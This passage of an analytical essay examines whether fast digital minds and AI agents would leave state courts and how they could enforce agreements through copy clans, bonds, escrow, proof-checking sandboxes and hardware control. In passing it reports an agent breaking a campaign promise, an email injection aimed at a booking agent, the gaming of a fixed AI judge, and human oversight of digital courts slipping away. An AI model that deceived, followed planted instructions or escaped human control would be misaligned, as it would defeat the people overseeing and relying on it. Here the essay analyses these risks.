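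These remedies mostly come after the harm. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers, without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for the dealers in 1963. In 1980 a steel company recruited 155 people to vote at a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law. With their votes, the meeting rejected a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company in 1988, after the maker of the plastic pipes had spent years competing without the code's approval.

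American antitrust law tries to make up for such delays by awarding victims three times their losses. Suppose a boycott earns its members $10 million and costs the victim the same amount. Triple damages of $30 million deter the members only if they think their chance of losing in court is more than one in three. Secrecy lowers that chance, and damages paid years later may not revive a business that has closed.

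A court can sometimes suspend a private penalty until it has heard the case, as one did when FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities. States can also require notice and a hearing before a private body acts, though this gives a real cheat more time to move money or find new victims. Both measures help only outsiders who know about the decision and can challenge it at once. They would not have helped a woman a guild never allowed to train, or the sixth employee of a manager whose earlier victims had to keep quiet.

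## Would speed drive digital minds out of human courts?

Human outsiders often wait years for a court to help them. A digital mind that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would find the same wait much longer, and some people expect such minds to abandon the state's courts for that reason. Their argument has five premises:

1. Digital minds will think much faster than humans.
2. Delay will therefore cost them more.
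3. Private judges could work at their speed.
4. Digital minds could enforce those judges' rulings without the state.
5. States will stay about as slow as they are.

If all five are true, digital minds will take their disputes elsewhere, and human-run states will keep only formal authority over them. Slowness was seldom the main reason humans left state courts, so each step of the argument needs checking.

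### How fast would they think?

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed forecast. Hanson imagines a world in which computers can cheaply run emulations of particular human brains, or "ems." He estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, between about a millionth of human speed and a million times human speed. He thinks the typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed.

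Distance limits how useful higher speeds would be. People can react in roughly a tenth of a second, so a mind running 1,000 times as fast would react in a ten-thousandth. Light travels about 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between minds 15 kilometres apart. Hanson therefore estimates that such minds could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they were within 15 kilometres of each other.

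Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and Hanson picked some of his numbers because they were simple to work with. Present AI systems are built differently from brains, and researchers have no agreed way to measure their subjective speed, or to tell whether they have one. These systems already read and write much faster than people, so it is fairly safe to assume that digital minds would be quicker than humans, but the figure of 1,000 is much less certain.

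### What would waiting cost?

For a digital mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a two-year lawsuit lasts 2,000 subjective years. As the table shows, private systems designed for humans would not be much better. Its last column uses another of Hanson's forecasts, that the em economy would double every few weeks. If it doubled once a month, two years would bring 24 doublings and multiply output by about 16.8 million.

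| Procedure | Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000 | Growth of an economy that doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay decides on a refund | 2 days | 5.5 years | 1.05 times |
| ICC emergency order | 15 days | 41 years | 1.4 times |
| Collecting a debt through Singapore's courts | 164 days | 450 years | 42 times |
| Expedited ICC award, if on time | 6 months | 500 years | 64 times |
| A two-year lawsuit | 2 years | 2,000 years | 16.8 million times |

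Hanson argues that running ems faster should not raise growth much. He expects rapid growth mainly because factories could make new workers as quickly as they make machines. An economy could therefore grow slowly even if its minds ran fast.

A digital mind could avoid waiting through its lawsuit by saving a copy of itself with the case file and restarting the copy when the judge was ready. It could also run a copy at human speed to follow the case. If Hanson is right about costs, running a copy for two years at human speed would cost about as much as running it for 17.5 hours at 1,000 times human speed.

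The effects of fast growth are harder to avoid. Say a court awards $10,000 that the debtor should have paid two years earlier. If investments grew by 3% a year, the delay cost the winner about $600, whether the winner thinks at human speed or 1,000 times faster. If investments doubled every month, the winner could have turned the $10,000 into about $168 billion. New York's usual interest on judgments, 9% a year, would bring the award to only $11,800. A debtor who had invested the money would keep almost all the gains, and so would have a very strong reason to drag out the case.

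A slow court could solve much of this problem by awarding interest at the market rate. Better still, it could order the debtor to pay the disputed sum into an investment account at the start, and decide two years later who owned the account. This would protect the winner even if the debtor went bankrupt in the meantime. But the court would have to make that first order quickly, before the debtor spent or hid the money.

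Interest on a delayed award cannot make up for some harms. Hanson expects ems to fear mind theft, in which someone copies a mind without permission and enslaves or tortures the copy. If the thief ran the copy at 1,000 times human speed until a trial two years later, the copy would experience 2,000 years of suffering. Speed of thought matters directly here because the victim could not pause during the wait. A firm waiting for permission to sell a product could pause, but its competitors would keep working.

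Hanson also thinks the em era might last only a year or two, based on the lengths of earlier economic eras. A two-year lawsuit could then outlast the era.

Delay would therefore harm digital minds most when they needed urgent protection or when the economy was growing extremely fast. For an ordinary debt in an economy like today's, a fast mind would lose about as much from waiting as a human would.

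### Could private judges keep up?

A digital arbitrator could probably keep up with digital minds. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed and needed three subjective weeks to read the papers, hear both sides and write an award, it would finish in half an hour. It might also have better evidence than a human judge. Hanson suggests that an archived copy of someone could help clarify what that person knew or intended, so a court might question a copy that a party saved of itself on the day it signed the contract.

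Evidence from outside the computer would still arrive slowly. If the dispute were about damp maize and an inspector took a day to reach the lorry, a judge running at 1,000 times human speed would wait almost three subjective years. A private judge would have no advantage over a public one in such a case. Distance would also slow hearings. A signal at the speed of light takes about 0.07 seconds to go from London to Singapore and back, which is more than a minute to a mind at that speed. Parties in the two cities could exchange written arguments but not hold a normal conversation, so the fastest courts would probably serve a single city.

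A quick ruling is of little use if the loser can ignore it. Even the ICC's emergency arbitrators usually need a court's help to freeze a bank account. Digital minds would need their own way to enforce rulings, such as damaging the loser's reputation, keeping its deposit or cutting off the computers it ran on. Otherwise, they would still have to go to the state.

### Could states hire fast judges?

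If a digital mind can work as a private arbitrator, a government can employ one as a judge. On Hanson's assumption about costs, a faster judge would cost no more per case. A judge running at 1,000 times human speed would cost 1,000 times as much per hour but need a thousandth of the hours.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the rules and courts that markets depend on were made by and for humans. They say that AI agents, which are programs that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, will need new "digital institutions" to organise their deals and judge their disputes. Their main concern is identity rather than speed. Courts can deal with people and companies partly because states register them, but there is no such register for AI agents, so a seller whom an agent cheated might not know whom to sue.

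They consider two ways to make agents accountable. A state could require a person or company to answer for everything a registered agent did. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and someone who told an agent to "go make $1 million" might have foreseen very little of what it did. Alternatively, the state could treat agents as legal persons, as it does corporations. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, but it would need assets that a court could seize.

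Hadfield and Koh also ask how long an agent's record should last. A permanent blacklist would deter cheating but might also exclude an agent because of an accident. Without secure records, agents might erase or falsify their own. Hadfield and Koh mention the private institutions of medieval merchants as a precedent, citing the model by Milgrom and colleagues. The Champagne fairs are a better precedent for public institutions, because the count's officials ran their courts and registered contracts.

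Fast public judges would give digital minds less reason to leave state courts, but humans might still lose control of those courts. If a digital judge ran at 1,000 times human speed and decided one case every subjective day, it would decide 1,000 cases per calendar day. A human appeal panel that reviewed one case a day would see 0.1% of them. Like Meta's Oversight Board, the panel would matter only to the extent that its rulings changed how the other cases were decided. Letting every loser appeal to a human would restore human control but bring back the delay.

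Control could pass to digital minds inside the state's own courts, so the argument's conclusion could be right even if its premise about slow states is wrong.

### When the law will not hear them

Digital minds might turn to private ordering simply because human courts refuse to hear them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) points out that under present law AI systems have no rights or duties and belong to the companies that make them. A contract between a person and an AI is unenforceable at best. Under such law, a digital mind would need private judges even if it thought no faster than a human, just as the Mafia needs its own ways to collect drug debts.

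Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They would also give AIs the right to a fair legal process, since a contract is of little use to someone who cannot enforce it. They propose these rights to protect humans. They model humans and a capable AI with different goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

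In their view, a promise not to switch AIs off would not reliably prevent this, because humans would give something up by keeping it and AIs would expect them to break it. Trade benefits both sides, so both have a reason to continue it. Suppose it brings each side an extra 300 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, all future trade is worth 2,700 today. Peace is then worth 5,700 to each side, more than the 5,000 it would get from attacking a peaceful partner. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so on these numbers trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

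The plan works only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AIs were better than humans at everything. An AI that could earn $100 from an hour of computing would rather pay a person $30 for a repair than use that hour to do it. But people need energy to live, and an AI that was short of energy rather than chips might do better to take theirs. Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan would then fail. Hanson's forecast is worse for the plan, because he expects that humans in an em economy could not earn wages. They could still trade what they owned, but only until they had sold it all.

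Some writers would give AIs stronger rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI should own the computing power it needs to exist and its own weights, the stored numbers that make up the model, and that nobody should be able to take these away. It leaves open how to count digital agents that can copy themselves. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) favours some features of corporate-style personhood because lawmakers could choose which rights and duties to assign. But it notes that a single running copy may use servers in several cities or countries. A court hearing a debt claim might first have to decide which country's law applied and which copies owed the money.

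Legal rights would let digital minds use human courts but would not make those courts faster. The rights would probably help most with deals between AIs and people, because the people would want a court they trusted. Two digital minds contracting with each other might still prefer a judge who could rule in half an hour.

### Humans as outsiders

People would find it hard to use a court that ran at 1,000 times human speed. If it gave each side 30 subjective days to reply, a human would have 43 minutes. Someone who slept for eight hours would miss 333 subjective days of the case. A human would need a digital lawyer and could not follow the arguments closely enough to check the lawyer's work.

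Private rulings could also affect many people who were not parties to them. Two digital firms might settle a dispute by agreeing that one would stop supplying a town, and cut off the supply before anyone there woke up. A state could require a week's notice of any private ruling that affected humans. But a week is about 19 subjective years for a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, so the firms would have a strong reason to claim that their ruling affected no humans.

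Hanson is fairly hopeful about humans. He forecasts that their share of the world's wealth would fall, but their total wealth would grow quickly. He compares them to retired people today, whom others rarely kill or rob. He recommends mixing human and em institutions.

The comparison is reassuring partly because retired people use the same courts as everyone else and workers expect to retire one day. Ems would have a similar interest in protecting retirees. Hanson expects them to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries and to retire, often at slow speeds because that is cheap. They would then want laws that protect slow minds from fast ones. Those laws would protect humans only if they covered humans too, which is a good reason for humans and ems to share institutions early.

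### What present AI agents do

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether AI agents would make deals with one another without being told to. They ran 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days, each with six identical agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a little each time it called the model. An agent that ran out was eliminated. Agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity problems, but only three were available each day. They could also send messages, vote and give energy to one another.

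In a trial world with no work, the agents sent 76 public messages but never gave one another energy. In the 12 main worlds, where they could work, they made 86 transfers, about 30 of which saved an agent that could not have covered its next daily charge. In half of the main worlds, the agents elected a leader who handed out the work, and some candidates offered work in return for votes. One such candidate won but gave the work to others, and later admitted breaking its promise.

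The researchers supplied the work, the elections and the software that carried out transfers. They report no court among the agents, and the software did not make candidates keep their promises. They counted 20 loans across all the worlds, but included only loans repaid within a day, so the figure does not show how many borrowers defaulted.

An agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, proposed a private legal system. Its post of 7 February described a smart contract that would hold a buyer's money in escrow until the seller delivered. If the two disagreed, arbitrators who had put up their own money as a guarantee would divide the payment. The agent's reason was that a seller might take the money and never deliver, which is a problem of enforcement rather than of slow courts.

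The post is weak evidence that agents need such a system. The agent presented it as a submission, as if to a competition, and people had already built similar services, such as Kleros. For *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 361,605 Moltbook posts and examined what a typical agent reads before it writes. Over 99% of that text was preset files and instructions, and less than 1% was the post it was replying to. They inspected only one agent closely, though most agents on the site use the same software. They also cite a study that found signs of human influence in 54.8% of Moltbook agents.

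Dube and colleagues found that agents did not automatically remember the posts they had read. A reputation mechanism on Moltbook would therefore need someone to keep records, as the judge does in the model by Milgrom and colleagues.

AI agents learn from human writing, so they may propose escrow and arbitration simply because people do. Behaviour that changes with need is better evidence that agents are responding to their circumstances. Zhang and Shang ran four worlds in which running out of energy no longer stopped an agent. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where it did, although agents still competed for work and traded votes for it. The agents' generosity evidently depended on whether energy mattered.

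Researchers could test the speed argument in a similar way, by giving agents an outside judge and varying how long the judge took and whether it accepted claims from AIs. They could then see when the agents appointed their own judge. If the agents did this whenever the outside judge was slow, that would support the speed argument. If they did it only when the outside judge refused to hear them, legal standing would be the better explanation.

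## How could digital minds enforce agreements among themselves?

A digital arbitrator might rule in half an hour, but the winner would still need a way to make the loser comply. *Rules*, the chapter on law in Hanson's book, warns that where enforcement is weak, tough competition rewards cheats who only look successful. Digital minds could respond by dealing mostly with copies of themselves, much as diamond dealers rely on relatives, or by asking strangers to put up money in advance. People have long used both methods, but the versions for digital minds exist only as forecasts, proposals and a few prototypes.

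### Trust among copies

A copy clan consists of all the copies descended from one original digital mind. Hanson forecasts that ems (emulated human minds) would trust their clans more than people trust their families or even their identical twins. His description of copying suggests this is because a new copy starts with the same memories and mental habits as the original, so each knows the other's past and can largely predict how the other will behave. Outsiders also know the whole clan by one name, such as "John", so its members share a reputation.

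That shared reputation matters because many copies would not last long. Hanson expects most of the work of ems (emulated human minds) to be done by "spurs", copies that a mind makes at the start of a workday and ends or retires by its close. A spur has no future business to lose by cheating, but its clan, the other copies of the same mind, does. Suppose a spur could gain $1,000 by cheating a customer, and the news would cost each of the clan's 10,000 other working copies $1. Those copies would lose $10,000 in total, so the clan has good reason to send out only copies that will not cheat.

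Hanson also expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, which would know one another very well. A vast population of strangers would then work more like a trade association with 1,000 members, half the size of the New York Diamond Dealers Club. Customers could rely on a clan's past behavior without knowing whether a particular copy was honest. The leading clans would be close-knit in Ellickson's sense, but Hanson expects them to discriminate against less common ones. A mind from an obscure clan might find it as hard to enter their trade as someone without family ties finds it to enter the diamond trade.

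In this forecast, clans also handle finance, liability, politics and wage bargaining as units. Holding the clan liable makes sense because a single em would own little that a creditor could take. Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages down to at most about four times the cost of the computers and services an em needs.

### Answering for one another

Kin groups often answer for their members where courts are weak, as Somali clans do when relatives pay compensation for a killing. Peter (2014), in *Rule of the Clan*, a blog review of a book by the legal historian Mark Weiner, credits Weiner with a coherent theory of why societies without effective courts and police need such collective liability. It helps victims because they need to know only which group the wrongdoer belongs to, and they can still collect if he has fled or died. This would matter even more among digital minds,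 because a copy that cheated could erase itself a second later.

Peter adds that the system rules out some individual rights. A group that is held liable for what its members do will want to control them. Writing in Cato Unbound, Weiner compares traditional clans to the Mafia and Mexican drug gangs, which have similar solidarity and feuds and are hard to leave. A copy might find it even harder to leave, because outsiders could keep treating it as a member of the clan whose mind it shared.

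Strong loyalty within a group may also go with weaker trust in outsiders. *The Clan and the Corporation* (2015), which compares China and Europe over the last thousand years, argues that moral commitment within a group makes its rules easier to enforce. *Kinship Systems, Cooperation and the Evolution of Culture* (Enke 2017) finds that societies whose ancestors had loose kinship ties cooperate and trust broadly. These societies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about copies. But it suggests that clans could easily enforce agreements among their own members and still need another way to deal with strangers.

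### Where copies would fail one another

Identical minds can have conflicting interests. If two copies each want to be rich, they want the same money. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that copying produces identically motivated agents when the original's goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they do not refer to whoever holds them. "This bridge should be built" is a non-indexical goal, but "I should be rich" is not.

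One elected leader among Zhang and Shang's identical agents broke its campaign promise, which is a little evidence that sharing a model is not enough to make agents keep their agreements. Ems would probably inherit human self-interest along with human memories. Hanson expects clans to promote unity by keeping their members from arguing or competing with one another.

Copies would also grow apart. An em at 1,000 times human speed would live about 83 subjective years in a calendar month, so two copies that separated for a month would spend a human lifetime apart. Each would know what the other had been like before they separated. A clan could limit this by regularly replacing older copies with fresh ones, as it would already do with spurs.

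A clan of copies can also share a single weakness. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with an exact copy of a mind could experiment on it until they found a psychological vulnerability, then use the same attack on the entire clan. Shared weaknesses would also make copies poor at checking one another's work. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a proposal for governing AI agents with different owners, concede that if several agents check a result using the same underlying model, their errors become almost perfectly correlated, so agreement among ten of them is little better evidence than one agent's judgment.

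Nepotism could harm a clan's dealings with outsiders. Hanson thinks it would be a worse problem for ems than family nepotism is for people, and that it could make professional experts unreliable. *Rules* adds that em clans may be even better than human families at forming coalitions, so stronger legal safeguards might be needed to keep them from influencing judgments. If 1,000 clans supplied most of the judges and most of the litigants, many judges would belong to a clan that was an ally or rival of one side.

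### Who owes the debt when a mind copies itself?

Clans can answer for their members only if everyone knows what a copy inherits. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, describe three possible rules for an AI agent that sells a skill and then copies itself:

- **New supplier:** the copy is a separate business. It owns the skill, does its own work and keeps its own pay.
- **Licensed capacity:** the copy adds no new participant. A temporary program does each task and then disappears, and the owner of the skill receives the payment.
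- **Successor:** the copy joins a lineage and inherits its promises but not its money. All members share one duty, and whichever of them does the work collects the pay and releases the others.

Gurney and Morstatter simulated the same 64 route-planning tasks under each of three rules, with 16 original agents, 16 copies and eight customers. The licensing rule produced 24 economic participants, while the other two produced 40. Every task succeeded, so the simulation did not test who is liable for a broken promise. Gurney and Morstatter say that it reveals nothing about incentives.

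Each rule about copies would let a dishonest mind escape its obligations. If copies count as new suppliers, a mind that has borrowed 1,000 can hide the money, make a copy with a clean record and delete itself, much as an anonymous trader returns under a new name. If copies count as licensed capacity, the duty falls on a temporary program with no account, so the customer can't collect damages unless the owner is also liable. If copies count as successors, they inherit the debt, but the surviving members might owe all of it and have no assets, so creditors would want a rule that transfers the money along with the debt.

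A clan that answered for every copy would also face a new kind of fraud, because a thief could steal a copy and make it sign debts in the clan's name. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history, which would help a clan prove that it had never authorised the copy.

Punishing individual copies might achieve little. Bostrom and Shulman argue that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would defeat a legal system that relies on the fear of personal punishment. Suppose a clan sends copies to steal 1,000 each and pass the money on at once. If the victims' protectors catch and delete eight copies in ten, and each costs 10 to replace, the clan still gains an average of 992 per theft. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever created such minds. Sanctions could also target the clan's money, which is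 easiest to take if the clan has deposited it in advance.

### How large must a bond be?

A party that posts a bond puts up assets in advance and loses them if it breaks its promise. The other side does not need to know the party's character or expect to deal with it again.

Suppose a party gains g by breaking the agreement, and a judge detects the breach with probability p and takes the bond, B. The breach brings in g and costs p × B on average, so keeping the promise pays if

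p × B ≥ g, which means B ≥ g / p

If a party would gain g = 1,000 from a breach and the judge detects breaches with probability p = 0.8, the bond must be at least 1,250. If the judge detected only one breach in ten, the bond would have to be at least 10,000.

This assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even when the judge detects the breach. If the cheat must also give it back, a bond of 250 is enough. A bond of 250 would also be enough if detection cost the cheat 1,000 in future trade, so reputation and bonds can replace each other. The judge's mistakes raise the bond needed. If the cheat keeps the gain and the judge wrongly takes the bond from one honest party in twenty, the bond would have to be 1,333, and honest parties would lose about 67 per deal on average, which is more than many deals earn.

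Digital minds could also improve detection in ways that people cannot. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer where copies of two ems can discuss confidential facts freely because only a single yes or no comes out. If methods like this raised p from 0.8 to 0.99, the bond would fall from 1,250 to 1,010.

A bond also costs its owner the return the money could have earned elsewhere. The table shows this cost for a bond of 1,250, first at a return of 5% a year and then in an economy like the one Hanson imagines, where investments double every month.

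| Time until settlement | Cost at 5% a year | Cost if investments double monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | Less than 0.01 | 0.60 |
| One day | 0.17 | 29 |
| Six months | 31 | 79,000 |
| Two years | 125 | 21 billion |

Whoever held the bond could invest it, which would remove much of this cost, but the owner still could not use the money for other deals. A trader who makes one deal a day and settles each within a day can reuse the same 1,250. If settlement takes two years, the trader needs 730 bonds at once, or 912,500. Bonds work well only when someone can settle deals quickly, which is one of the better arguments that speed would push digital minds towards private judges. Many ems could not afford 1,250, however, so their clan or an insurer would probably have to post it.

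### What does it cost to bribe the judge?

Traders can combine a bond with escrow, in which a third party or a program holds assets until the agreed conditions are met. The buyer's payment goes into escrow with the seller's bond, so the buyer cannot refuse to pay and the seller cannot vanish with the money. A ruling on any dispute is easy to enforce because the assets are already in escrow. But someone must still judge whether the seller delivered, and whoever can persuade that judge gets the money. Milgrom and colleagues did not solve the problem of a cheat who bribes the judge in their model of the medieval fairs.

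One answer is to make the judges post bonds too. Suppose two sides are fighting over 100,000, and four votes out of five decide the case. Each judge has a stake of 20,000 and is certain to lose it for taking a bribe. A cheat must offer each of four judges a little over 20,000, or about 80,000 in total, to win 100,000. The bribe is worth paying. The stakes must be more than 25,000 each to prevent it, and more than 50,000 each if the chance of discovery is only one in two. In general, the judges are safe only if

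votes needed × stake per judge × chance of discovery > sum in dispute

Judges who expect to earn fees for years have more to lose, so they need smaller stakes.

In AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang make the judges' combined stakes equal to the value of the project they oversee. They calculate that bribing enough judges would cost 67–80% of that value, depending on the size of the panel, and call such bribery irrational. It is irrational only if a cheat could not steal more than that share. Taking a judge's stake also requires the votes of at least two-thirds of the panel, so four bribed judges out of five could protect one another. The threat of losing a stake would then depend on a separate watchdog.

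In AgentCity, agents vote on working rules, which become smart contracts, and ordinary software carries them out. Human judges decide what happens when something goes wrong. Each agent has a human owner, who can lose a stake if the agent misbehaves. The stake needed to deter cheating follows the bond formula, with an added term for the share of the stake that the judges take. If they take only half, the required bond in the example above doubles to 2,500.

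Human judges keep people in charge but would be slow for fast digital minds, although AgentCity can automatically freeze suspicious work until the judges decide. Ruan and Zhang planned tests with up to 1,000 agents, but their paper reports only pilot runs with five. At its default settings, AgentCity would pay out $98,700 a month and take in $51,000, so its human overseers would have to adjust the fees or rewards.

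### Bonds that pay by formula

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system for companies whose AI agents work on other people's databases, code and cloud services. Recourse fixes in advance how to measure the damage an agent causes, so that the judge has little to decide and a bribe is worth less.

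The company that runs an agent posts a bond and registers a contract. The contract states what the agent may change, how to repair a mistake, which losses the bond covers and how to calculate the payment. Suppose the agent deletes too many rows from a customer's database. Software first restores a saved version. A formula then calculates a payment of at most $1,000 from signed records of how many rows are still missing and how long the database was down. Anyone who posts their own bond can challenge a false claim within a fixed period. Arbitrators decide unclear cases.

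Someone must find it worthwhile to check the claims. A challenger wins the claimant's bond if right and loses an equal bond if wrong. If each bond is 100 and checking costs 20, a challenge is profitable only if the challenger is at least 60% sure of winning. Small or obscure claims may attract no challengers.

In simulations with deliberate faults, Recourse roughly halved uncompensated losses compared with a system that only checked permissions and repaired what it could. In one comparison, these losses fell from 5,000 to 2,470 units, but only 1,198 units of the reduction came from bond payments. The other 1,332 came from not carrying out some risky actions. An ordinary company that held the money under the same rules did exactly as well. The blockchain's advantage is that nobody can refuse to pay out or suppress a challenge, which matters when the parties have no company they both trust.

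The system did much worse when its assumptions failed. When nobody challenged false claims, losses were about five times as high. When challengers colluded, the false-rejection rate reached 58%. A bond of ten times the largest payment covered eight simultaneous failures but not 16. That shortfall is a concern for copy clans, whose members could all make the same mistake on the same day.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a working prototype but tested it only on their own machines and a public test network, with a stand-in for the arbitrators and no real money. Recourse also excludes data leaks, irreversible payments and damage to reputation, because nobody can agree on a reliable limit for those losses beforehand.

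### Proof before action

Some harms are too serious to settle with money afterwards, so *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes preventing the breach instead. The AI agent works inside a sealed program, the Airlock, which controls its access to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so leaving the search to the agent keeps the software that both sides must trust small.

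In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 payment. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that it meets the family's conditions. The hotel then gets a rating of 5, and the agent gets the same 5 when it asks again. It books another hotel, rated 8, for €900. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent proves that it has made all the bookings and that the consulate has granted the visa, it can collect the €300 without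 the family's approval.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove, in a software-checked proof, that the contract's limits hold for any agent, including a malicious one. This guarantee is stronger than any bond's, because a bond only makes cheating unprofitable. But the proof depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. If a booking tool is described as capping all charges but the hotel can still add a fee, the family could spend more than €2,000. The contract must also say what the parties actually want. The paper deals with one agent under one contract, and the travel story is an illustration, not a trial with customers.

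The hotel ratings also need a judge. When the parties sign, they choose one, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and agree to accept its verdict as the truth. The model has no bank account to receive a bribe, but an agency that could run the same model privately might try hundreds of photographs and reviews until it found a set that earned an 8. Bostrom and Shulman fear this kind of experiment on an exact copy, and it could be much cheaper than bribery. A fixed digital judge is therefore safest when the parties cannot practise on it or choose the evidence it receives.

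### Treaty bots

Two rival clans might want an agreement that can't be written as a formula, such as a promise not to prepare an attack on each other. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a "treaty bot", an AI that both sides build or accept, could enforce it, though they think that for many purposes the bot would need to be at least as capable as a human. Exact copying could preserve the bot's commitment to the treaty indefinitely.

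The two sides could build the bot together so that both understand how it works, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Instead, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it. The less skilled side would then not have to fear hidden tricks, but it might not be able to design a bot good enough for the job.

Treaty bots and the Airlock both rely on one side checking something it could not easily have made. The Airlock is much easier to trust because it only checks proofs and its code is small. Nobody has built a treaty bot, which would have to make its own judgments, and researchers cannot yet inspect a capable AI system well enough to be sure how it will act. Bostrom and Shulman are also less sure that AI would help rivals reach an agreement than that it would help enforce one.

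### Control of the hardware

A treaty bot or a judge can take only what it controls. A bond stops deterring a party once the gain from cheating exceeds the money it has put up, and a party with nothing left to forfeit can ignore the judge. The last resort among digital minds would be control of the computers, power and network links they run on. Whoever controls a mind's computer can slow the mind down, pause it or delete it.

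Two digital firms could agree that their hosting company would pause either one if it ignored an arbitration award. The company could do so within seconds, as Apple can remove an app, and could restart the firm if the award turned out to be wrong. Deleted ems could be restored from archive copies, which Hanson expects they could afford to save at least every five subjective minutes. Losing all access to computers would probably hurt a clan more than losing some of its copies.

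A hosting company's threat to cut off the loser of a dispute is weak if the loser can run elsewhere. A clan spread evenly over 20 hosting companies would lose a twentieth of its computers if one of them cut it off. The companies would have to act together to impose a larger loss, and then Cowen's objection to protection agencies applies. Hosts that can jointly exclude a cheat can also exclude a competitor or a clan that refuses to pay higher fees.

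Control of hardware is also worth stealing. Friedman thinks honest agencies could outspend thieves because stolen goods are worth less to a thief than to their owner. That might not apply here, since a captured computer could be worth as much to its captor, who can run their own copies on it. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about war. An attack that kills a country's people destroys its production, but hackers who replace a digital population and leave the machines intact can take the production for themselves. A hosting company that can switch off its clients might therefore be tempted to do so without a judgment against them.

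Zhang and Shang's simulations offer only slight evidence about this sanction. Their agents shared energy far less when running out was harmless, but none could cut another off as punishment. The argument in *Against Coercion* would rule out the sanction altogether.

For now, people and companies own the computers that digital minds run on, and those computers are within the territory of states. Two digital minds could agree to let a host switch off whichever of them cheated, but they could not stop the host's owner, or a government with power over that owner, from switching off both.

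## What hold would slow states keep over fast digital orders?

A government that can have a computer switched off has power over the minds running on it, but it may not control what those minds decide among themselves. Economists and constitutional writers have long distinguished the right to decide from control over what happens, and their work helps explain how a state could keep that right while losing control.

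### When the boss is too busy to check

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss and a subordinate choosing a project. The boss has formal authority, the right to decide. Whoever controls the choice in practice has real authority. A boss who understands the options has both, because she picks her favourite whatever the subordinate recommends. If she does not understand them, the subordinate has real authority, because she approves his recommendation rather than choose blindly and probably do worse.

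Suppose the boss has a 30% chance of understanding the options and the subordinate has an 80% chance. She makes the choice 30% of the time. He makes it 56% of the time (70% × 80%), and in the other 14% neither knows enough to act. If she takes on more subordinates and her chance falls to 3%, each of them makes the choice almost 78% of the time, even though her legal powers have not changed.

Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a project will stay useful for T days, and each day of checking gives the boss, at first, a chance h of finding out which project is best. On average, the subordinate's choice is worth a share α of what the best project would bring her. If we ignore interest, she approves it without checking when

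α / (1 − α) ≥ h × T

If h is 10% and α is a half, she approves at once any project that lasts ten days or less. For a project that lasts 1,000 days, she would skip the check only if she expected the subordinate's choice to be worth at least 99% of the best one. For a project that lasts one day, she would skip it even if she expected the choice to be worth only a tenth of the best one. A digital firm that thought and traded 1,000 times as fast as a human one could compress a 1,000-day project into one day, and an official would then have good reason to approve its plans unread.

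The model assumes that the subordinate's choices benefit the boss on average. A boss who expected harm would refuse everything. The model also assumes that nothing happens until the boss approves. Private digital arbitrators would not ask for approval, so a state would have to find out about their rulings and stop them afterwards.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and she can delegate it only informally. By the same reasoning, a legislature that recognised digital courts could later withdraw its recognition, as Honduras did when it repealed the law behind Próspera. But it could overturn a particular ruling only if it knew about it.

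### Queen and prime minister

In *The English Constitution*, the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot described a state in which power had moved but appearances had not changed. He divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which win people's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which govern. The Queen headed the dignified part and the prime minister the efficient one. A century earlier, the crown still had a real choice of ministers. Bagehot compared such a constitution to an old man who still dresses in the fashion of his youth, though he has wholly changed underneath.

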